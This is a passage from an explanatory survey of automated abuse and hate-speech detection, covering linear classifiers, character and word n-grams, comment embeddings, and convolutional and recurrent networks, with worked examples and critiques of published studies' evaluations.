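s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are the numbers in the vector, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The classifier flags the message if s is above 0. Suppose b is −1 and the weights are 0.9 for "stupid", 0.4 for "you", −1.5 for "thanks" and 0 for all other words. With plain counts, "You are stupid" scores −1 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.3, so the classifier flags it. "This game is stupid" scores −0.1 and "Thanks for fixing my stupid mistake" scores −1.6, so it flags neither.

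The support vector machine, or SVM, is one method of finding the weights. It tries to put abusive messages above 0 and clean ones below, with a gap between them. Let y be +1 for an abusive training message and −1 for a clean one. The penalty for each message, called the hinge loss, is

loss = max(0, 1 − y × s)

An abusive message with a score of 1.4 costs nothing, one with 0.3 costs 0.7, and one with −0.5 costs 1.5. The penalty therefore applies to misclassified messages and also, as Zhang (2024) explains in *Soft-Margin Support Vector Machines*, to correctly classified ones that lie too close to the boundary. The SVM then minimises

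½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The margin, meaning the band between scores of −1 and +1, has a width of 2/‖w‖, so smaller weights give a wider margin. The developer chooses C. A low value keeps the weights small even if some training messages end up inside the margin or on the wrong side. This is useful because the vocabulary is often larger than the number of messages. Without such a limit, the program could give a large weight to any word that happened to occur in one abusive message.

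Logistic regression uses the same score but converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

"You are stupid", with a score of 0.3, gets a probability of 0.57. Training usually proceeds in many small corrections. After reading a message, the program changes each weight by

η × (label − p) × x

where the label is 1 for abusive and 0 for clean, and η is a small step size. If annotators labelled "You are stupid" as abusive, the error is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43, and with a step size of 0.1 all three words gain 0.043. "You" and "are" will lose most of this again, because they also occur in many clean messages. "Stupid" will lose less. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights here as well.

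Like a weighted lexicon, both methods look up a number for each word, add up the numbers and compare the total with a threshold, but the numbers now come from labelled messages. The program can give a friendly word a negative weight that offsets a rude word, and it can count an innocent word as evidence of abuse. A moderator can still read the weights, but changing one by hand is riskier than deleting a word from a list, because the program chose all the weights together.

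Linear classifiers did well against other methods that use the same features. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, logistic regression and a linear SVM beat naive Bayes, decision trees and random forests (which combine many decision trees). *Anatomy of Online Hate* (Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues, 2018) compared five classifiers on YouTube and Facebook comments, and a linear SVM with TF-IDF also did best there, with an average F1 of 0.79. This is probably because thousands of words each provide a little evidence, and a linear classifier can add it all up, while a decision tree classifies each message using only a few features.

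### Harassment on Kongregate, Slashdot and MySpace

Yin and colleagues trained a linear SVM to find harassment on three sites. Their data contained only 42 harassing posts out of 4,802 from the gaming site Kongregate, 60 out of 4,303 from the technology forum Slashdot, and 65 out of 1,946 from the social network MySpace.

Mishra and colleagues write that the classifier used three groups of features. The first was the TF-IDF value of each word. The second was the TF-IDF values of pronouns and foul words, since harassment often combines the two, as in "you idiot". The third compared a post with those around it, which no word list could do. A post that has little in common with its neighbours may be an attack rather than a contribution to the discussion.

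Because harassment was so rare, Yin and colleagues duplicated the harassing posts. Giving a support vector machine five copies of a post has the same effect as multiplying that post's hinge loss by five, so the classifier can no longer achieve a low total loss by ignoring the rare class.

Duplication can make cross-validation unreliable, though, if researchers copy the posts before dividing the data, because the same post can end up in both the training set and the test set. With one extra copy of each post and ten random parts, this happens to about 90% of the pairs. It isn't clear whether Yin and colleagues made their copies before or after dividing the data. Their low scores make leakage on this scale unlikely, because an SVM usually classifies the posts it was trained on correctly.

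With all three groups of features, the classifier had an F1 of about 0.3 on Slashdot and MySpace and somewhat above 0.4 on Kongregate, which was better than with word weights alone. Flagging every post would have given an F1 between 0.02 and 0.06, so the classifier had learned something, but it was far from reliable. The figures are also rough because there were so few harassing posts. On Kongregate, finding one more would raise recall by 2.4 percentage points.

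### "Television" as evidence of anti-Semitism

Warner and Hirschberg (2012), in *Detecting Hate Speech on the World Wide Web*, looked for hate speech that contains no slurs. The anti-Semitic websites they examined rarely used openly insulting words and often disguised their claims as scholarship. The researchers treated detection as a problem of word meaning. A word such as "banker" can have its ordinary sense or be part of a stereotype, and the surrounding words help to show which.

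Warner and Hirschberg collected about 9,000 paragraphs with words related to Judaism or Israel. Three annotators labelled 1,000 of them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63. They then generated features from single words, word pairs and triples, parts of speech, and groups of words that occur in similar contexts. Each feature got a weight based on how much more often it occurred in one class than in the other, and a linear SVM combined them.

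The strongest single-word indicator that a paragraph was anti-Semitic was "television", because the paragraphs contained many conspiracy theories about the media. The strongest indicator that a paragraph was not anti-Semitic was "black". Neither word would be on a list of insults or friendly words. The weights also show how much a classifier depends on its sample, since "television" would be a useless indicator on a site about television.

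The simplest version did best, with an F1 of 0.63 (precision 0.68, recall 0.60). It used only 13 words, all of them signs of anti-Semitism. The version with all 3,537 features reached an F1 of only 0.47. The program had about 90 anti-Semitic paragraphs to learn from, so most of the longer patterns occurred too rarely for it to estimate their weights.

These scores depend heavily on the labels. One of the researchers had corrected the annotators' majority votes, mostly where the annotators seemed to have missed hate speech. Judging by the published error rates, this raised the share of anti-Semitic paragraphs from about 6% to 9%. With the uncorrected labels, a classifier of the 13-word type had an F1 of just 0.12 and found 7% of the anti-Semitic paragraphs. The corrections may well have been right, but nobody else checked them independently. Warner and Hirschberg also seem to have calculated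 the feature weights from all 1,000 paragraphs before cross-validation, which would make the scores too high, as with Razavi and colleagues' program.

Two of the annotators also had an F1 of 0.63 when scored against the corrected labels. This scoring counted as errors the cases that the annotators later said they had missed, so the equal scores don't mean that the program judged as well as people do.

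The classifier wrongly flagged a neutral question about what knowledgeable Jews say. Most of the training paragraphs containing the word "jews" had apparently been hostile. The classifier also missed a paragraph that cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. All three annotators had recognised that paragraph as anti-Semitic because it combined references to Zionists and the film industry with a figure in quotation marks.

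### Word and character n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. Adding word n-grams to the vector restores some of the word order. For example, "shut up" gets its own position and weight, separate from those of "shut" and "up". But the number of possible n-grams grows quickly with n, and most occur only once or twice.

Character n-grams help with misspellings. To a classifier that uses whole words, "stupid" and "stuupid" have nothing in common. If "stuupid" did not occur in the training messages, it has no weight at all. The three-character n-grams, or trigrams, of the two words are:

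- stupid: stu, tup, upi, pid
- stuupid: stu, tuu, uup, upi, pid

Three of the four trigrams in "stupid" also appear in "stuupid", so most of what the program learned about the first word carries over to the second. Unlike edit distance, this requires no list of correct spellings. Harmless words can also share trigrams with insults. "Cupid" shares two with "stupid", but training on clean messages about Cupid would lower the weights of those trigrams and give "cup" a negative weight. The method fails on "s t u p i d", which shares no trigrams with the normal spelling.

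Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, compared the two kinds of n-gram on a dataset that many later studies reused. They searched Twitter for slurs and for terms such as "immigrant", "victim card" and the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, which attracted sexist remarks about its female contestants. They labelled 16,914 tweets, 3,383 of them as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither.

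The researchers labelled tweets using a list of 11 criteria, several of which concern meaning rather than vocabulary. For example, a tweet counted as offensive if it stereotyped a minority negatively or defended xenophobia. An outside annotator then reviewed the labels. The dataset's kappa of 0.84, mentioned earlier, is probably higher than two people would have reached independently, because the reviewer was checking existing labels. About 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism. For example, the researchers labelled as sexist a tweet that called some contestants "just horrible", but the reviewer did not.

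Logistic regression with character n-grams of up to four characters had an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for word n-grams. The researchers do not say how they averaged F1 over the three classes. Adding the message writer's gender, guessed from names and pronouns, raised F1 by only 0.0004, and adding location and message length lowered it slightly.

The n-grams with the largest weights for racism were mostly fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim". Those for sexism included fragments of "sexist" and "Kat", the name of a contestant. The classifier had therefore learned topics more than insults. Waseem and Hovy quote a harmless tweet that argues against banning Muslims, and these weights would push the classifier towards labelling it racist. The classifier also used n-grams from users' profile descriptions, and because nine accounts wrote all the racist tweets, it may have partly recognised those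 users rather than racism.

Three other studies compared words with characters. *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?* (Mehdad and Tetreault, 2016) used nearly a million comments from Yahoo, *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) used Wikipedia discussions, and *Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media* (Malmasi and Zampieri, 2017) used 14,509 tweets. The scores are comparable within each row of the table, but not between rows.

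| Study | Measure | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | F1 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Mehdad and Tetreault | F1 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | AUC | 0.946 | 0.962 |
| Malmasi and Zampieri | Accuracy | 77.5% | 78.0% |

Character n-grams did better in all four studies, though the difference in the last one is negligible. Mehdad and Tetreault suggest, plausibly, that people disguise their words when they expect a filter or a moderator to catch them, so character n-grams should help most on moderated sites. Among the comments on which their two versions disagreed, the character version did best on disguised words, such as mixtures of letters and digits.

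They used an SVM whose features measure how much more common each n-gram is in abusive comments than in clean ones. With words, this SVM had an F1 of 0.70, but ordinary logistic regression reached 0.73, so the gain from using characters is smaller when compared with the better word-based classifier. Character n-grams alone had an F1 of 0.77, close to the 0.78 that Nobata and colleagues got on the same comments with a much larger set of features.

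In Malmasi and Zampieri's experiments, accuracy fell from 77.5% with single words to 73.8% with word pairs and 67.4% with triples. Combining all their features, 5.5 million in total, gave 77.5%, the same as single words alone. More training data might have helped, since accuracy was still rising slowly with all their data in use.

### Separating hate speech from other offensive language

The word lists in the previous section could not distinguish hate speech from ordinary swearing. A classifier that learns word weights can to some extent, because annotators judge some slurs hateful nearly every time and others only occasionally.

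*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) built its dataset from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech. It identified 33,458 Twitter users who had tweeted terms from the lexicon, collected 85.4 million of their tweets, and drew a random sample of 25,000 that contained such terms. At least three paid workers judged each tweet. Of the 24,802 tweets in the final set, 5% were labelled as hate speech, 76% as offensive but not hateful, and the rest as neither. As a detector of hate speech, the lexicon would therefore have had a precision of about 5% on these tweets. Some of the tweets labelled as neither were in the sample only because Hatebase lists words such as "bird" and "charlie".

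The classifier was a logistic regression with one set of weights for each class, and it assigned each message to the class with the highest probability. Its features were the TF-IDF values of single words, word pairs and word triples, along with parts of speech, readability, sentiment and counts of items such as hashtags.

The classifier's precision of 0.44 on hate speech is a large improvement on the lexicon's. It mislabelled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hate speech, but offensive tweets outnumber hateful ones by 15 to 1. Out of every 100 tweets in the dataset, it correctly labelled about 3 as hate speech and wrongly gave the same label to about 4 offensive ones.

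Even these figures may be too high. The researchers used cross-validation to choose a model, then trained the final version on the entire dataset and used it to label the same tweets. They don't make clear whether the published scores come from tweets the classifier had not seen.

Many errors followed directly from the word weights. The classifier missed a tweet that called everyone who was not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant "foreign filth", because it contained no slur. It did best on common kinds of hate speech, such as anti-black racism and homophobia, but missed a call to deport Chinese people from Los Angeles. False alarms included quotations from rap songs and a gay man's praise for the casting of an openly gay actor. The labels also had faults. Workers had apparently marked one tweet as hateful because it described curiosity with a sexist insult, and they tended to judge racist and homophobic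 terms as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. The data's download page, *hate speech and offensive language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), also points to a later paper by the team on racial bias in the data.

Malmasi and Zampieri had similar difficulties with a set of tweets that they credit to the same researchers. Their best SVM correctly labelled 7,000 of the 7,274 inoffensive tweets, but only 1,050 of the 2,399 hateful ones. It labelled 1,113 of the hateful tweets as only offensive, more than it recognised as hateful. For 91.6% of all the tweets, at least one of their classifiers gave the right answer, but none of the features led to the right answer for the rest.

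### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

Wulczyn and colleagues had a much larger set of labels. They wanted to measure how common personal attacks were in 63 million comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, too many for people to read. At least ten paid workers labelled each of 115,737 comments. About a third of these were a random sample, in which 0.9% were attacks. The rest came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those comments were attacks. Agreement among the workers was modest, at 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, allows for chance agreement.

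The researchers used this disagreement in training. If seven of ten workers called a comment an attack, they could label it 0.7 rather than 1. This raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.946 to 0.956 when its features were words, but only from 0.9618 to 0.9624 when they were characters. The gain is notable because AUC here measures how well the scores predict the majority vote, which is what the ordinary labels record.

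They also compared the classifier with groups of workers. For 8,000 comments with 20 labels each, they treated ten workers' labels as the correct answer and tested how well other workers predicted it. One worker had an AUC of 0.885, the average of three had 0.955, and the logistic regression classifier had 0.972. By this measure the classifier was as good as five workers. It also beat three workers, but not five, at predicting what share of people would call a comment an attack. The comparison was with paid workers who saw comments in isolation, not with experienced Wikipedia editors.

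Wulczyn and colleagues counted attacks using a threshold at which precision and recall were both 0.63. The classifier flagged only 0.34% of the comments that were not attacks, but attacks are so rare that these false alarms made up more than a third of all flagged comments. The errors mattered less for counting, because when precision and recall are equal, there are as many false alarms as misses, and the number of flagged comments matches the number of attacks.

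The word "thank" was one of the classifier's important features. The researchers checked that their estimates were also accurate for comments with and without this word, and for different years and types of user. The totals were therefore about right, but a moderator who used the classifier to act on individual comments would still have been exposed to all its errors.

### What a sum of weights cannot represent

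In a linear classifier, a word adds the same amount to the score wherever it occurs. The example classifier above flags "You are stupid", but it also flags "You fixed that stupid bug", because both messages contain "you" and "stupid".

Better weights cannot always solve this problem. Suppose that a classifier has to flag "You are stupid" and "You are not clever", but pass "You are not stupid" and "You are clever". Let c be the part of the score that all four messages share, and let n, s and k be the weights of "not", "stupid" and "clever". The two insults require

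c + s > 0 and c + n + k > 0

and the two harmless messages require

c + n + s < 0 and c + k < 0

Adding the first pair gives 2c + n + s + k > 0, while adding the second gives 2c + n + s + k < 0. They can't both be true, so no set of weights works.

Word pairs handle this case by giving "not clever" its own weight. But the classifier needs longer n-grams for "not very clever" and "not exactly clever", and enough examples of each to learn from. Any fixed n misses connections between words that are further apart. "You are a genius and he is an idiot" contains the same words as "He is a genius and you are an idiot", but only the second insults the reader. The phrase "you are an idiot" is four words long, and adding a comma and a few more words in the middle would make it too long for most n-gram classifiers to capture.

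The words alone also don't show whether a writer is attacking someone, quoting an attack or answering one. One user in the 2017 dataset used a homophobic slur to insult someone for being racist, and another complained that a sports team's name was a slur. Developers can add features for such cases, as Chen and colleagues did with grammar and Yin and colleagues did with neighbouring posts. But people are then writing rules by hand again, and the classifier learns only how much weight to give each one.

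Wulczyn and colleagues tried a small neural network that can represent combinations of n-grams, so that "not" could change the effect of "clever". With character n-grams, AUC rose only from 0.9624 to 0.9659. Either such combinations rarely matter in Wikipedia attacks, which are often blunt, or some 70,000 training comments were too few for the network to learn them.

Another weakness is that each word has a separate position in the vector. A classifier trained on a thousand abusive messages containing "idiot" learns nothing from them about "imbecile", even though people use the two words in nearly the same way. Character trigrams don't help here, because the two words have none in common.

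## Did vectors for whole comments beat counting words?

In 2015, six researchers at Yahoo replaced word counts with a list of 200 numbers for each comment and reported a small improvement. Colleagues soon tested the idea on the same comments and found that counting short runs of characters worked much better.

The new method was meant to fix two weaknesses of bag-of-words vectors, which consist almost entirely of zeros and treat all words as equally unrelated. The Yahoo comments had a vocabulary of 304,427 words, partly because every disguised spelling counts as a separate word. Le and Mikolov (2014) point out in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* that in such vectors "powerful" is as far from "strong" as from "Paris".

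### How words get their vectors

A word embedding is a list of numbers for a single word, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues presented word2vec, a well-known program for computing word embeddings, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). It needs only a large amount of ordinary, unlabeled text.

One version of word2vec learns to predict a word from the words around it. People write both "idiot" and "imbecile" after "you are such an", so the program can predict both words well only if it gives them similar numbers. If a classifier then learns from labelled comments that "idiot" is a sign of abuse, it will also count "imbecile" as one, even if no labelled comment contained that word.

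### How a comment gets its vector

Le and Mikolov extended this method to whole texts by giving each text a vector of its own. The Yahoo researchers called the method paragraph2vec and used it as follows:

1. Give every word and every comment a vector of 200 random numbers.
2. Pick a word in a comment. Average the vectors of the five words before it, the five words after it and the comment itself.
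3. Use this average to calculate a probability for every word in the vocabulary.
4. Adjust the vectors slightly so that the word that actually occurred would get a higher probability.
5. Repeat this for every word in every comment, and go through the whole collection five times.

If v_d is the comment's vector and c is the number of words on each side, the average is

v̄ = (v_d + sum of the 2c word vectors) / (2c + 1)

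The softmax function turns it into probabilities:

P(word) = exp(v̄ · v′_word) / Σ exp(v̄ · v′_u)

The sum runs over every word u in the vocabulary. Each word has a second vector, v′, which the program uses to predict that word. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and these products are 2 for "idiot", 1 for "genius" and 0 for "Tuesday". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the hidden word was "idiot", the program moves the second vector of "idiot" towards the average and the second vectors of the other two words away from it. It also adjusts the vectors that went into the average. The comment's vector is used in every prediction for that comment, so it comes to represent information missing from the neighbouring words, such as the topic.

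Adding up 304,427 exponentials for every prediction would be slow, so the researchers used hierarchical softmax. This method arranges the vocabulary as a tree, so that predicting a word takes roughly 18 yes-or-no decisions.

A comment posted after training has no vector yet. The program gives it a random one and runs the same training on its words, but changes only the new vector. Le and Mikolov needed about 30 minutes to do this for 25,000 film reviews on a 16-core machine.

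Finally, logistic regression classifies the comment as before, but with 200 weights instead of 304,427. A moderator can no longer learn much from reading the weights, because none of the 200 numbers stands for a particular word.

### A small gain over a weak baseline

Djuric, Zhou and colleagues, in *Hate Speech Detection with Comment Embeddings*, tested the method on 56,280 hateful and 895,456 clean comments from Yahoo Finance. In five-fold cross-validation, logistic regression achieved these results:

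| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Comment vectors | 0.8007 |
| Word counts | 0.7889 |
| TF-IDF | 0.6933 |

With so many comments, even the small gap between comment vectors and word counts is unlikely to be chance.

However, the TF-IDF result suggests that the comparison was poorly tuned. TF-IDF multiplies each word's count by a fixed number, which logistic regression can cancel by dividing the word's weight by the same number. Raw counts and TF-IDF therefore contain nearly the same information, and the gap of almost 0.10 between them probably comes from settings such as the penalty on large weights. If so, settings could also explain the much smaller advantage of 0.012 for comment vectors.

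The vectors placed spelling variants close together. The nearest neighbours of one disguised swearword were other spellings of it and related swearwords, including the innocent-looking "chit". But Djuric and colleagues had also deleted special characters and very common words, known as stopwords. Stopword lists usually include "you" and often "not", which matter a great deal in insults.

They also trained the vectors on all the comments, including those later used for testing. This is less serious than using test labels to choose features, because the training used no labels. But it makes the score weak evidence of how well the method would work on comments that arrive after training.

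The method's earlier success with film reviews was already in doubt. Le and Mikolov had reported an error rate of 7.42% (92.58% accuracy) in telling positive reviews from negative ones, compared with 8.78% for the best earlier method. When Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues repeated the test in *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (2014), they got 88.73% accuracy with paragraph vectors and 91.87% with weighted word n-grams. They could reproduce the original figure only if they did not shuffle the reviews, so they called it invalid. If the files list all the positive reviews before the negative ones, the training order may leave a trace of the label in the vectors.

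### The same comments, counted by character

*Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content* (Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues, 2016) compared many kinds of features on Djuric and colleagues' data, again with five-fold cross-validation. It also used two other sets of Yahoo comments, from Finance and News. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Features | Finance, F1 | News, F1 | Djuric data, F1 | Djuric data, AUC |
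|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.537 | – |
| Lexicon with learned weights | 0.656 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.7597 |
| Style, such as length, punctuation and polite words | 0.558 | 0.601 | 0.512 | 0.6463 |
| Grammatical links between words | 0.689 | 0.748 | 0.651 | 0.7902 |
| Word n-grams | 0.722 | 0.740 | 0.741 | 0.8532 |
| Character n-grams | 0.726 | 0.769 | 0.774 | 0.9037 |
| Average of word vectors trained on news articles | 0.602 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.7851 |
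| Average of word vectors trained on Yahoo comments | 0.653 | 0.698 | 0.671 | 0.8409 |
| Comment vectors | 0.680 | 0.758 | 0.672 | 0.8521 |
| All features | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.783 | 0.9055 |

Character n-grams were the best single kind of feature in every column of the table. Adding all the other features raised AUC by only 0.002 on Djuric and colleagues' data. It helped more on the Finance and News comments, but the table doesn't show which of them were responsible.

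Nobata and colleagues built their own comment vectors and got an AUC of 0.8521 on the data where Djuric and colleagues had reported 0.8007. Part of the 0.10 gap between the original result and character n-grams therefore came from differences in implementation. Nobata and colleagues used 100 numbers per comment instead of 200, a window of ten words instead of five, and ten rounds of training instead of five. They also joined the vectors end to end instead of averaging them, and didn't clean the text. They made all these changes at once, so it isn't clear which ones helped.

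Comment vectors and word n-grams had almost the same AUC, but comment vectors had a lower F1 score (0.672 versus 0.741). Both methods found about 77% or 78% of the abusive comments, but comment vectors produced false alarms on about 3.4% of clean comments, compared with about 2.0% for word n-grams. Because clean comments outnumbered abusive ones by 16 to 1, the extra false alarms lowered precision from 0.71 with n-grams to 0.59 with comment vectors.

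Mehdad and Tetreault tried four versions of comment vectors on the same data. The best used 300 numbers per comment and a ten-word window. Its AUC was slightly higher than that of an ordinary logistic regression on word n-grams (0.85 against 0.84), but its F1 was lower (0.66 against 0.73). Their version with 100 numbers and a ten-word window had an AUC of 0.82, which was 0.03 below Nobata and colleagues' version with the same settings. Windows of more than ten words made the results much worse, which Mehdad and Tetreault attribute to most comments having fewer than ten words.

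Paragraph vectors may be a poor fit for short comments in general. In *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec with Practical Insights into Document Embedding Generation*, Lau and Baldwin (2016) found that they clearly outperformed averaged word vectors on forum questions of about 130 words, but had a smaller advantage on sentences of about 13 words.

Mehdad and Tetreault's SVM with character n-grams had an AUC of 0.92. Combining it with comment vectors, word n-grams and a recurrent network raised this to 0.93. Character n-grams may have had an unfair advantage, though. According to Mehdad and Tetreault, the labels came from employees, users who reported comments, and programs that search for abusive patterns. A classifier that uses character n-grams can probably relearn such patterns more easily than one given only the 300 numbers in a comment's vector.

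### Trained raters and crowd workers

For a more reliable test, Nobata and colleagues had three trained raters label several thousand comments from March and April 2015. The raters agreed 92.2% of the time on whether a comment was "clean" or "abusive", with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.843. When they had to say whether the abuse was hate speech, profanity or another derogatory remark, kappa fell to 0.456.

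Online crowd workers, who earned two cents per comment, had a kappa of only 0.401 on the choice between clean and abusive, and 0.213 on the finer categories. Yet their raw agreement on the first task was 86.7%, not far below that of the trained raters. The formula for kappa implies that chance agreement was about 50% for the trained raters and 78% for the crowd. This would happen if the workers gave one of the two labels to about 87% of the comments. They may have been reluctant to call comments abusive, or may have seen fewer abusive ones. Comparing the kappas therefore probably exaggerates how much less reliable the crowd was.

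The researchers then tested their full classifier on 1,000 clean and 1,000 abusive comments from the set labeled by trained raters. F1 was 0.839 on the 1,766 comments where all three raters had agreed, but 0.431 on the other 234. Of those disputed comments, half of the ones the classifier flagged as abusive had been rated clean by most of the raters.

### A year of new comments

Nobata and colleagues also studied whether a classifier gets worse as language changes. They divided a year of comments into consecutive slices of 20,000 and compared three classifiers. One learned from the large original dataset and was not retrained. Another learned only from the latest slice, and the third from all slices so far. They tested each classifier on the next slice.

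The classifier trained on all slices so far did best on both Finance and News. On the last slice, its F1 was about 5% higher than that of the unchanged classifier, although the original dataset was larger. Most of the benefit of adding slices came from the first few. Training on only the latest slice of 20,000 comments gave an F1 roughly 5% below that of the unchanged classifier on News, and 10% to 15% below both other classifiers on Finance.

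These results support regular retraining, at least on Yahoo. They don't show whether comment vectors become outdated faster than n-grams, because the classifiers used all the features together.

### What an average leaves out

Averaging word vectors discards word order, and a little algebra shows how close the result is to a weighted word list. Suppose a comment has n words with vectors v₁ to vₙ, and a linear classifier has weights w and a constant b. Its score is

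s = b + w · (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

Multiplying by n does not change whether the score is above 0, and it gives

n × s = (b + w · v₁) + … + (b + w · vₙ)

Each word therefore adds the same amount wherever it occurs, as in the bag-of-words classifiers, so the problem with "not stupid" and "not clever" remains.

With vectors, similar words get similar weights, which helps when labelled examples are scarce. But with almost a million labelled comments, learning a separate weight for each word can work better. "Stupid" and "clever" also fit into many of the same sentences, so their vectors may be close even though a detector has to distinguish them.

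The classifier can also miss an insult in a long comment. Suppose b is −0.2, "idiot" contributes w · v = 1, and all other words contribute 0. The total is then 1 − 0.2n, so the classifier flags a comment containing "idiot" only if it has at most four words.

Djuric and colleagues' version of paragraph2vec averages the words in each window, so word order within a window makes no difference. Comment vectors trained with paragraph2vec are not exact averages of their words, but on the same data, Nobata and colleagues' comment vectors had almost exactly the same F1 as plain averages.

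Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, measured how much information about word order a sentence's vector keeps. They gave a classifier the sentence's vector and the vectors of two of its words, and had it predict which word came first. Guessing would be right half the time. With averaged word vectors, the classifier was right 70% of the time, probably because some words usually come before others. With vectors from a recurrent network, which reads the words in order, it was right up to 91% of the time. A single vector can therefore keep much of the word order if the program that makes it takes order into account.

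Recent results on abuse are similar. In *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026) used different models to turn each of 360,493 English comments into a single vector, then trained the same kind of classifier on each model's vectors. Vectors from bge, a model that takes each word's context into account, gave an AUC of 0.828. Vectors from potion, a smaller model derived from bge that averages word vectors, gave 0.777. Shortening the bge vectors from 1,024 numbers to 64 lowered their AUC only to 0.824, so the length of the vectors doesn't explain the gap.

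### Word vectors in later networks

Later networks still used word vectors but did not average them at the start. A convolutional or recurrent network takes in one vector per word, in order, and learns from the labels how to combine them. The vectors can come from word2vec or a similar program, which gives the network some information about a word before it is trained on any labelled abuse.

New spellings are still a problem, since word2vec has no vector for a word missing from its training text. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016), Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues solved this by giving vectors to character n-grams and adding them up to represent a word. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) describes a version with n-grams of three to six characters. "Stuupid" then gets a vector even if it wasn't in the training text, and some of the n-grams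 that make up that vector are also in "stupid".

Detectors using word vectors did not always beat those using word counts. In *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025) merged three datasets into one of 48,049 posts and trained several networks on vectors from word2vec or GloVe, which builds its vectors from counts of how often words occur together. The best of these networks was 87.2% accurate, while a set of decision trees using TF-IDF reached 88.6%.

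## What did convolutional and recurrent networks add?

Convolutional and recurrent networks process the words of a message in order, with one vector per word. They can correctly classify all four sentences about being stupid or clever, which no linear classifier of single words can do. But when researchers compared these networks with n-gram classifiers on the same messages, the networks' F1 or AUC was mostly 0.01 to 0.04 higher, and word order explains only part of the improvement.

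### Filters that detect short phrases

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides a set of filters along the text. Each filter is a block of learned numbers that covers a fixed number of neighbouring words, usually between one and five. At every position, the program multiplies the filter's numbers by those in the word vectors and adds up the results. For a filter that covers two words, the score at position i is

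score = f₁ · xᵢ + f₂ · xᵢ₊₁ + b

where xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ are the vectors of the two words, f₁ and f₂ are the two halves of the filter, and b is a constant. The program keeps only the filter's highest score in the message, a step called max-pooling, and changes it to 0 if it is negative. A linear classifier then combines the results of all the filters.

Suppose a CNN has two such filters. The first filter detects negated praise. It gives 2 points for "not" in the first position and 2 for "clever" in the second, and its constant is −3. The second filter detects insults without a negation. It gives −2 for "not" in the first position and 2 for "stupid" in the second, and its constant is −1. All other words count as 0.

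In "You are not clever", the first filter gives "You are" −3, "are not" −3 and "not clever" 1, so max-pooling keeps the 1. The second filter's highest score is −1, which becomes 0. If the final classifier adds the two results and subtracts 0.5, the message scores 0.5 and the classifier flags it. "You are stupid" also scores 0.5, while "You are clever" and "You are not stupid" score −0.5 and pass. Without max-pooling and the change to 0, the calculation would be another sum of word weights.

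Word pairs also solve this problem, but a filter has the advantage of working on word vectors. The vector for "smart" is close to the one for "clever", so the filter also gives "not smart" a high score, even if no labelled message contains that phrase. Most of these networks also adjust the vectors during training, which can move opposites such as "clever" and "stupid" further apart.

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, examined the filters of CNNs trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. One filter that detected praise gave "is surprisingly good" a score of 9.42 but "is not good" only 1.7, because "not" in the middle contributed −3.4. Many filters detected several unrelated kinds of phrase. One that responded to praise such as "am so grateful" also responded to "go wrong", because reviewers mostly use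 that phrase in "can't go wrong".

Max-pooling returns a score for every filter, even if nothing in the message matches it well. Jacovi and colleagues found that they could discard the low scores, about 44% of the total, without making the classifier less accurate.

Like n-grams, convolutional filters have a fixed width, so a two-word filter can't cover all of "not very clever". Max-pooling also discards the position of each match, so the final classifier has no information about which phrase came first.

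### A memory with gates

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that serves as its memory. In the simplest version, every new word changes the whole list, so information from early words tends to fade. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) reduce this problem with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of its memory the network keeps.

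An LSTM has a separate memory cell, c, and three gates:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell to keep, the input gate i sets how much of the proposed new content c̃ to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell to pass on as the hidden state h. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

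A GRU has only two gates and no separate cell. Zhang, Robinson and Tepper (2018), in *Detecting Hate Speech on Twitter Using a Convolution-GRU Based Deep Neural Network*, chose it because it has fewer numbers to learn, which should help with small datasets. Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017), in *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, give its equations as

rₜ = σ(W_r xₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r)

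zₜ = σ(W_z xₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)

h̃ₜ = tanh(W_h xₜ + U_h (rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b_h)

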